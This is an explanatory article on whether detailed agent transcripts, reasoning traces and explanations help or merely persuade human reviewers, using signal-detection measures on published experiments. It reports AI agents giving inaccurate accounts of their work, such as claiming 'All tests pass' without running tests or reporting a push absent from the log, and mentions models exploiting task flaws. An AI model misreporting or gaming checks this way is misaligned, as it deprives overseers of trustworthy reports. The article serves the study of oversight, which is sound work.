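# When detailed agent transcripts make human overseers trust flawed work more

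## What a reviewer of an AI agent's work is given to read

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a file system. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent keeps opening files, running commands and responding to the results, often for dozens of steps with nobody watching. Afterwards a person, the reviewer, has to accept or reject the work. Redoing the task would defeat the purpose of delegating it, so the reviewer usually reads a transcript, which is the complete human-readable record of the agent's run.

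Experiments with explanations, reasoning and action logs have had mixed results on whether a fuller record improves review. In some, people who saw more became more willing to accept the AI's output but no better at noticing its errors. The effect depends largely on what they were given to read.

### The layers of a transcript

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a conscientious overseer would have to follow: the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them, its exchanges with other software, and its output. Most of this reaches the reviewer in three layers.

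The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Reviewers often never see it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can ask for a reasoning summary, a shorter text that a different model makes from the trace. On the newer models the default is an empty field, accompanied by an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only the company's servers can open. A setting still in beta shows short progress updates between one tool call and the next. So when a product displays "the model's reasoning", the reviewer may well be looking at one model's digest of another model's text. (Whether even the full trace matches what produced the answer, its faithfulness, is a separate problem.)

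The action log lists each tool call the agent made and what the tool returned. The software that runs the agent writes the log as the calls happen. The agent chooses the actions but does not write the log, so the log is the only layer that can be used to check the other two.

The last layer is the final report, the agent's own account of what it did and found. Many users read only this layer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs behind them in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the actions in its session. When a language model estimated the mix of actions from the report alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

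The one-in-eleven figure is less damning than it sounds, because it mostly measures how short the reports are. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session cannot score above 7 percent, however honest and well chosen the claims are. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions, so a report's shortness gives a reviewer almost no warning of those later changes.

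The content of the claims is a bigger worry. About a third of them concern outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", and a log often contains nothing that shows whether such a claim is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. That share does not apply to reports in general, because the sample came from claims that simple matching rules had failed to place. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass" in its report after searching through the test files without running a test. In another, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared server, but the log contains no push command.

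The reports were also biased towards the agent's original plan. Agents abandoned about 28 percent of the steps they had announced. The further a session strayed from its plan, the more the order of events in the report resembled the plan rather than the log.

### A good log with a wrong result

A reviewer who reads the log can catch a report that the log contradicts. Errors are harder to catch when the report and the log agree but the work is still wrong. In an invented example, a charity asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its donor list before the charity mails a printed appeal.

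| Layer | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Reasoning summary | Some donors appear more than once. Names vary in spelling, so matching on email address is safer. |
| Action log | Opens the donor file: 6,240 rows. Saves a backup copy. Writes a script that keeps the first row for each email address. Runs the script: 5,828 rows written, no errors. Searches the new file for repeated addresses: none found. |
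| Final report | I removed 412 duplicate entries and confirmed that no email address appears twice. The list is ready for the appeal. |

The agent made a backup, gave a sensible reason for its method and tested the result. The final report matches the log, which shows that 412 rows are gone and no email address appears twice. But 342 donors never gave an email address, and the script treated all those blanks as the same address. It kept the first of these donors and deleted the other 341. Only 71 of the 412 deleted rows were real duplicates, and several hundred supporters will get no letter.

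This is a silent defect, a fault that no failed test or error message reveals. The only clue in the log is the line about keeping the first row for each email address. A reviewer could find the fault by stopping there to ask what happens to donors who have no email address, but the rest of the log shows a clean run and a passed check.

### Who reads the record, and for what decision

The most common reviewer is probably the user who set the task and must decide whether to accept the result. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agent products turn users into overseers whether or not they wanted the job, because the same person pursues a goal, approves the agent's steps and judges the result. Constant requests for permission also wear people down until they approve steps without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

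A programmer reviewing an agent's code has a more formal decision to make: whether to merge it into the code that colleagues and customers depend on. In the ordinary pattern Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe, the developer comes back to a message about edited files and a fixed bug, perhaps glances at the changed lines, and moves on. They cite interviews with seventeen developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of a full review.

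The staff of AI companies read transcripts for another purpose, to find out whether a run shows misuse of the model or misbehaviour by it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists automatic monitoring of its employees' use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and monitoring of proposed code changes. Software does most of the reading and people read the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which a model searched the unfiltered conversations for dangerous biology and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Staff read the 62 that came from neither the company's own teams nor deliberate attack exercises, plus 30 of the exercises picked at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a search in which the first pass left 9.2 million transcripts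 for closer review, far more than any staff could read.

Users mostly see work that is fine, while staff see runs that a filter has marked as suspicious. A user who accepts flawed work bears the consequences directly. If staff wrongly accept a run, they may end the only investigation it will get.

### The hope and the worry

The argument for showing reviewers the log is that following the process should help them trust good work and catch bad work. A reviewer who sees only the charity's finished list has little chance of noticing who is missing, but the log contains the decision that went wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich trace this idea to the view, from research on trust in automation, that people rely on a machine appropriately when they have accurate information about how it works and how well it performs. OpenAI makes a related case for monitoring a model's plain-language reasoning,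 which gives reviewers another place to look for problems. Its models had become adept at exploiting flaws in their tasks, and the company considers it impractical, perhaps impossible, for a person to check more than 10,000 lines of complex code by hand.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, raises the rival worry that a record can persuade regardless of the quality of the work behind it. Lumbroso calls this danger "explanation-shaped output calibrated for approval rather than truth". Suppose two agents write that they resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. One sentence may be a true account and the other a gloss that heads off questions, and a reader who has only the sentence cannot tell which it is. To tell them apart, the reader needs to see the changed lines and a reason that would have been different if the older version had been the right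 one. The argument is conceptual, and Lumbroso illustrates it with three delegation episodes from personal experience, which the paper says are not controlled evidence.

The charity example gives some support to both sides, because the same few lines of log contain the clue and four good reasons for a reviewer to stop looking for it.

### Automation bias and overreliance

The worry is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Even a highly motivated operator cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The classic remedy was to make operators write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing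 what they are.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how people rely on a fallible computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 students flew a simple simulator, half of them with an aid that prompted them to act. All the students knew that the gauges were always right, and those with the aid knew that it could be wrong. Students with the aid still missed 41 percent of the events that the gauges showed but the aid did not flag, compared with 3 percent for students without it. When the aid prompted them to do something the gauges contradicted, they followed the prompt about 65 percent of the time.

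This tendency to rely automatically on a machine's output is usually called automation bias. When it leads someone to accept a wrong AI output, that is overreliance. Neither term implies that people would do better without the machine. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events overall, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid helped on the many events where it was right and hurt on the twelve where it was silent or wrong, a harm that the overall average alone would have hidden.

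### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, now mentions automation bias by name. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that tidies a mailing list would not normally count as high-risk.

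The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must supply it in a form that enables the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
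- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, the article also requires two competent people to each verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Awareness is a weak requirement. Skitka's students knew that the aid was fallible and still followed it. The article sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch, and a provider could arguably meet the clause on automation bias with a warning in the manual. The law journal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that placing the duty mainly on providers does not adequately address the design and working context that cause the bias, and that courts and regulators would find an awareness requirement hard to enforce.

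The duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed it days before that date, according to The National Law Review. Under the European Union's amending regulation, Article 14 will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI that forms part of products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

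### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that a detailed transcript "makes reviewers trust the agent more" may mean any of these:

- The record raises trust ratings. Reviewers who see it give the agent higher marks on a questionnaire.
- The record raises acceptance overall. Reviewers approve a larger share of everything the agent produces.
- The record raises acceptance of flawed work. Reviewers approve more of the outputs they should have rejected.

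People's ratings of their trust in an aid can differ from how they act on it, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other. The students in Skitka's study guessed that about 82 percent of the aid's prompts were correct. The true figure was 94 percent, so their stated trust was too low, but they still obeyed most of the wrong prompts. Aviation Today also describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

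The overall acceptance rate is just as uninformative about errors. Suppose an agent produces 80 correct pieces of work and 20 flawed ones. Without a transcript, reviewers accept 50 of the correct pieces and 10 of the flawed ones. With the transcript, they accept ten more, which raises the acceptance rate from 60 to 70 percent whether those ten are correct or flawed. If all ten are correct, the transcript has worked as its designers hoped. If all ten are flawed, reviewers now accept every flawed piece the agent produces.

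Real results tend to fall between these extremes. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This supports both claims about acceptance but doesn't settle the one about trust ratings. However, a reviewer who accepts more work, good and bad alike, may be readier to agree without being any worse at telling the two apart.

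## How to measure whether a transcript informs or only persuades

A transcript informs reviewers if it helps them accept correct work and reject flawed work. It merely persuades if it makes them more willing to accept the agent's work, whether or not it is correct. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs work whose quality is already known and separate acceptance rates for correct and flawed work.

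### Two acceptance rates

Take again the agent that produces 80 correct pieces of work and 20 flawed ones. Without a transcript, the reviewers' decisions fall into four cells:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct pieces | 50 | 30 |
| 20 flawed pieces | 10 | 10 |

Each row gives an acceptance rate, which is 62.5 percent (50 out of 80) for correct work and 50 percent (10 out of 20) for flawed work.

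Suppose a transcript leads the reviewers to accept ten more pieces, eight correct and two flawed. The acceptance rates rise to 72.5 percent for correct work and 60 percent for flawed work. The reviewers now make the right decision on 66 pieces instead of 60, but they would have done about as well by accepting ten of the rejected pieces at random.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, can separate a reviewer's skill at spotting flawed work from their readiness to accept work. In its simplest model, each piece of work gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is, and the reviewer accepts it if that impression clears a personal threshold. Correct work makes a better impression on average, but the impressions of correct and flawed work overlap. If the two sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the acceptance rates for correct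 and flawed work are enough to calculate the distance between the curves, which measures skill, and the position of the threshold, which measures readiness.

The distance between the curves is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(acceptance of correct work) − z(acceptance of flawed work)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 16 percent about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 accepts flawed work as often as correct work. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting accepts 69 percent of correct work and 31 percent of flawed work. At a d′ of 2, those shares are 84 and 16 percent.

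The leaning itself is the response bias:

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of correct work) + z(acceptance of flawed work)]

The value of c is negative when people are generally inclined to accept and positive when they are generally inclined to reject. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to people who receive advice from an AI, counting correct advice that they follow as a hit and wrong advice that they follow as a false alarm.

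In the example above, the transcript raises d′ only from 0.32 to 0.34, while c falls from −0.16 to −0.43. This transcript persuades rather than informs, because nearly all of the change is in how readily overseers accept work, with little improvement in their ability to tell correct work from flawed work.

The value of c can be misleading because it measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. If a transcript makes correct work look better but doesn't change how flawed work looks, the midpoint rises and c becomes more negative, even though the reviewers haven't lowered their threshold. It is safer to look first at the acceptance rates for correct and flawed work.

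The calculation also breaks down when someone accepts all four correct pieces in a test, because z is infinite for an acceptance rate of 100 percent. The usual fix is to add a half to the count and one to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90 percent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this correction. With only four pieces of each kind, the highest possible d′ is then 2.56, and one changed decision can move it by 0.76. One person's score on such a short test is mostly noise, so it makes more sense to pool the answers of a whole group.

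### Why trust ratings and overall accuracy mislead

Trust ratings are popular partly because researchers can collect them without knowing which pieces of work were correct. But Skitka's students obeyed an aid more than their stated trust in it would suggest, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

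Ratings carry some information about behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation between people. This correlation doesn't show whether they followed the advice when it was right. Self-reported reliance was also higher among people who used the AI's explanations in their decisions and lower among those who used the underlying evidence. A designer who aimed for high ratings might therefore end up with reviewers who read the AI's explanation without checking the work.

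Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be a misleading measure. If an AI is right more than half the time, people who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones become more accurate simply by accepting more of its answers. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the formula for this effect. With an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, reviewers who accept answers at random are right 50 percent of the time if they accept half of them, 58 percent if they accept 70 percent, and 70 percent if they accept all of them.

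They also give an invented example of two explanations that produce equal accuracy by opposite routes. For 100 answers, of which 70 are correct, it works out as follows:

| | Correct answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| First explanation | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Second explanation | 60 | 30 | 60 |

Reviewers catch every error with the first explanation but also reject much good work, and they catch no errors with the second. The two explanations would look equally good in an experiment that reported only accuracy.

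A milder version occurs in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the gain did not come from catching more errors, since people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them. The paper warns against taking the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

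### When the reviewer already has an answer

The two acceptance rates have a weakness of their own. A person who accepts a correct answer may have judged it well, or may simply have had the same answer in mind beforehand. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people for their own answer first, then showing the AI's advice and letting them revise. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree, and calculate two shares:

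- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Each person judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 71.9 percent without highlights and 69.5 percent with them. Trust ratings also hardly changed, averaging 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so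 an experimenter using only the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the highlights had no effect.

Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9 percent self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. It means that people without highlights switched to wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time, and they switched to right advice 29.6 percent of the time. They barely distinguished right advice from wrong (d′ is about 0.04) and mostly kept their first answer. People with highlights switched to right advice 38.9 percent of the time and to wrong advice 30.5 percent of the time (d′ is about 0.23), so the highlights may have informed them a little.

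People often keep their first answer when an AI disagrees with it. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues estimate that when the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in 34 percent of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, a clear bias towards rejecting the AI's answer. Including cases where they agreed with the AI would make the same people look much more willing to accept its answers, so a response bias is hard to interpret without knowing which cases were counted.

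Other studies use simpler scores. The switch fraction, one of the measures in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. It counts good and bad switches together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, reports that little research has examined whether the main approaches agree or are valid across different fields. A reader who sees a claim about "appropriate reliance" therefore has to look up what the researchers counted.

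Schemmer's measures suit tasks that a person can do alone, but the reviewer of an agent's work usually has no answer of their own. Schoeffer and colleagues add that asking reviewers for a first answer may anchor their second and so change the behaviour under study. For most transcript reviews, the two plain acceptance rates work better.

### One experiment worked through

In May 2026 Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati published an experiment that comes close to addressing the question of reasoning traces. Its results table contains the numbers needed for the whole calculation. They recruited participants online and assigned about 25 to each of five conditions. Each participant judged an AI's answers to eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, taken from a benchmark based on India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. Four problems were the same for everyone and four came from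 a larger pool. The AI had answered half of each participant's problems wrongly.

Participants first saw the problem and reported whether they could solve it. Then they saw the AI's answer, together with one of the following:

- nothing else
- the model's full reasoning trace
- a summary of that trace by a separate model, in under 250 words
- a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, which a model wrote after the answer was fixed
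- arguments for and against the answer, up to 250 words on each side.

Participants had to decide whether the AI's answer was correct. They earned a base payment of three dollars, plus 25 cents for each right decision. The problems were deliberately hard enough that most participants could not check the answers themselves.

The acceptance rates below are the published ones. The last two columns follow from them by the formulas above.

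| What people saw | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. They also conclude that only arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

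The table does not show that the trace persuaded people regardless of correctness. That would have raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers, but people who saw the trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the correct answers and 0.2 points fewer of the wrong ones. The trace has the highest d′ of the five conditions, slightly above that of the arguments for and against, and the two tie for overall accuracy at 60.4 percent. The trace's c is more negative than that of the answer alone, but c is misleading here because acceptance of wrong answers barely changed, so there is no sign that people lowered their threshold.

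The one-sided explanation fits the conclusion better, because it raised acceptance of correct answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Even so, its d′ is higher than that of the answer alone. Palod and colleagues also write that the arguments for and against were the only format that led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject more wrong ones. By their own figures, the summary also did both, raising acceptance of correct answers by 5.6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 3.2.

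*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim in a stronger form. This position paper, whose authors include all three of the experiment's authors, argues that people should not treat a model's intermediate text as showing how it reached its answer. It cites the experiment as showing that traces and summaries make people more likely to accept incorrect answers than the answer alone does, but the experiment's table has 54.0 percent for the trace and 51.0 percent for the summary, against 54.2 percent for the answer alone. The position paper's wider case rests mostly on other evidence, such as models that reach correct solutions after invalid traces, and this error does not affect that evidence. But a designer who hides the trace because of this claim would be relying on a result the experiment did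 not find.

### How much chance could explain

The experiment was too small to prove that the trace helped, with only about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition. The main evidence that arguments for and against reduce overreliance is the gap between 54.2 and 46.9 percent, which has a margin of error of about 14 points. The true effect could be a large reduction or a modest increase in overreliance.

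The same margin of error applies to the trace. Its measured effect on the acceptance of wrong answers is close to zero, but the data are also compatible with a rise of ten points, so Palod and colleagues may still be right about traces. d′ is 0.42 higher with the trace than with the answer alone, with a margin of about 0.5. Only the increase in the acceptance of correct answers is larger than its margin, and only slightly, at 14.6 points, give or take 13.

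These margins are if anything too narrow, because they treat every judgement as independent. In fact each person supplied eight of them, and half of the problems were the same for everyone. Ranking the five formats by d′ would be a mistake. (A test that could reliably detect a seven-point gap would need many hundreds of judgements per condition.)

### Readers who found the trace helpful

After each decision, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes in 83.0 percent of responses for the one-sided explanation, even though the model that wrote it had no access to the original reasoning. The figure was 72.4 percent for the arguments for and against, 64.0 percent for the summary and 56.5 percent for the trace. The trace had the lowest rating but the highest d′, which is another reason not to choose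 a format by asking people what they like.

The published percentages also allow a reconstruction of what people did with traces that they found helpful and with those that they did not:

| The reader called the trace | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful (113 responses) | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful (87 responses) | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

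When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, and their d′ was about 0.2. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted far fewer wrong answers, and their d′ was about 0.8. This difference supports the worry about persuasion much better than the main table does. Readers seem to stop checking once a trace makes sense to them, and to become wary when it confuses them. Slightly more than half of the answers behind the unhelpful traces were wrong.

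However, the experimenters did not control how helpful people found a trace. They asked about helpfulness after the decision, so someone who had just rejected an answer had a reason to call its reasoning unhelpful. The split may partly reflect people justifying a decision they had already made. Settling this would require an experiment that varies the clarity of the trace independently of whether the answer is correct.

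The effect of a trace may also depend on what the reader already knew. When people had no idea how to solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7 percent with the answer alone and 58.9 percent with the trace. When they reported knowing the answer immediately, it was 80.0 percent with the answer alone and 63.6 percent with the trace. Perhaps a long trace distracts people who could have checked the answer directly, but the second group is small and the participants sorted themselves into it.

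### "False trust" and the share of flawed work

Palod and colleagues also report a measure that they call false trust: of the answers that people accepted, the share that was wrong. If b is the share of all work that is flawed, the formula is:

false trust = b × acceptance of flawed work ÷ [b × acceptance of flawed work + (1 − b) × acceptance of correct work]

This number is useful to anyone who relies on the accepted work, but it depends heavily on b. In the experiment, b was one half, far higher than most people would tolerate from an agent they use every day. The next table applies the formula to the published acceptance rates, first with b = 1/2 and then for an agent that gets a tenth of its work wrong. It assumes that reviewers' acceptance rates would stay the same, though they might change if errors were rare.

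| What people saw | Half of all work flawed | A tenth of all work flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 7.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 7.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 8.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 7.1% |

With the trace, false trust drops from 41.9 percent in the first column to 7.4 percent in the second, although the reviewers are equally good at judging the work in both and accept 54 percent of the flawed work each time. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would score 50 percent in the first column and 10 percent in the second. False-trust figures from different studies can therefore be compared only if the share of flawed work was the same.

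False trust can also fall even when reviewers catch no more errors. It was lower with the trace than with the answer alone, but reviewers accepted almost the same amount of flawed work in both conditions. They accepted more correct answers with the trace, so errors made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted.

The choice between formats also depends on how much of the work is flawed. Reviewers have almost the same d′ with the trace as with the arguments for and against, but with the trace they accept more work, both correct and flawed. If the measured rates are exact and an agent produces 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them flawed, reviewers with the trace would accept 675 correct pieces and 54 flawed ones, while reviewers with the arguments would accept about 609 correct pieces and 47 flawed ones. With the arguments, reviewers would catch seven more errors but wrongly reject 66 more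 correct pieces, so that format is better only if one accepted error does more harm than about nine wrongful rejections. If half of the work were flawed, it would be better as long as an accepted error did slightly more harm than a wrongful rejection.

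## Whether to show an explanation with the answer

Before there were agent transcripts to study, researchers tested a simpler form of the same problem, in which a person gets an AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and decides whether to use it. The explanation is usually after-the-fact, meaning that it justifies an answer already fixed and doesn't record how the AI reached it. It may be a few highlighted words, a chart or a paragraph of prose. Agents also produce such explanations, for example when they defend their method in a final report.

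### Choosing the comparison

Many early experiments reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight of them in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in every one, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time on their own and 74.6 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time. When an AI is that much better than the people it advises, even an explanation that only persuades them to accept its answers will raise their accuracy.

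Comparing people who get an explained answer with people who get no help is also misleading, because the answer itself may have helped them. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 300 people predicted either whether a criminal defendant had reoffended or whether someone had a high income. A third of them worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a simple if-then rule that explained it. On the income task, people who saw explained predictions were clearly more accurate than people who worked alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. The benefit therefore came mostly from the prediction, which the researchers could not have known without the group that saw the prediction alone.

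People in this experiment followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart. The explanation did not significantly change how often they followed either kind, or how confident they were. This is the clearest null result in the early literature, but Alufaisan and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

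### Right answers and wrong answers

In their own experiment, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI and ordinary people were about equally accurate, so that blindly agreeing with the AI would not make participants more accurate. Some of the 1,626 participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right on 84 percent of them. Others answered 20 questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 65 percent. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and other groups also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and an argument of one or two sentences for the law questions. One of the researchers wrote equally fluent arguments for the wrong options on the law questions.

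Overall accuracy hardly changed when people saw an explanation as well as the AI's confidence score. On the beer reviews, it was 89 percent with the score alone and 88 percent when the software also highlighted the words that supported its answer. When the AI was right, people who saw an explanation did better than people who saw only the score, but when it was wrong, they did worse on the beer reviews and the law questions.

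On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. The abstract's claim that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness" therefore fits only two of the three tasks. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on the book reviews for themselves. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could find out that the AI was failing on easy cases. In a sample of written comments, 30 percent of people on the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 percent on the law questions. Someone reviewing an agent's work is usually closer to the people answering law questions, because the work is hard to judge unaided and nobody says afterwards which approvals were mistakes.

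People liked some of the explanations much more than the resulting accuracy justified. One format gave an expert-written argument for the AI's answer and, when the AI was unsure, another for its second choice. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of people who saw this format rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the confidence score. The gaps on the other two tasks were at least as large. People who saw this format were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score on any of the three tasks.

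### What a confidence score already does

The explanations added so little partly because the confidence score was already very informative. When Bansal and colleagues split each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the less confident half. A person who read carefully whenever the score was low, and otherwise agreed with the AI, would have closely examined nearly every error.

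Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores and explanations separately. Participants predicted people's incomes from census data, first alone and then with the AI's prediction, and could switch to the AI's answer if the two differed. In the first experiment, with 72 people, those who saw confidence scores switched more often than those who didn't when the AI was more than 80 percent confident, but not when it was less sure. People without the scores switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores therefore helped people calibrate their reliance, at least to the AI's own estimate of its reliability.

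The second experiment replaced the score with a chart showing how much each fact about the person raised or lowered the prediction. People with the chart switched about as often as people with neither chart nor score (p = 0.66), and no more selectively. But each group had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a difference large enough to matter. Its evidence against explanations is therefore much weaker than its evidence for confidence scores. Neither the chart nor the score significantly improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think this is because people were less accurate than the AI even on cases where its confidence was low, so knowing when to doubt it did not give them a better answer.

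An agent that finishes a long task seldom comes with a tested confidence score of this sort. A sentence in its final report such as "I am confident this is correct" is not a substitute, because nobody has checked how often such sentences are true.

### Explanations that contain the clue

The strongest argument for explanations is that they can expose bad reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. An AI gave its own ratings from the chest X-ray. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw these ratings with an explanation and 231 without one. The explanation was a heatmap that coloured the areas of the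 X-ray that had most influenced the AI.

Clinicians working without AI were right about 73 percent of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points when heatmaps were shown to explain its answers. The researchers also trained some models to be systematically wrong, for example by rating pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Their heatmaps coloured bones instead of lungs, which should have alerted clinicians to a problem, but seeing the heatmaps did not help them recover the lost accuracy.

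The explanation was accurate and showed the fault, but to use it, clinicians had to know what a heatmap represents, notice that this one highlighted the wrong place, and discard the AI's rating. A heatmap does not describe the fault in words, and a busy reader can take it as a sign that the software examined the image.

Other medical experiments have found little benefit from explanations, or were unable to detect harm:

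- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right on 82.5 percent of scans alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw an explanation. The last step was not statistically significant.
- In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced them, but explained suggestions did so no more than bare ones. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to have followed them.
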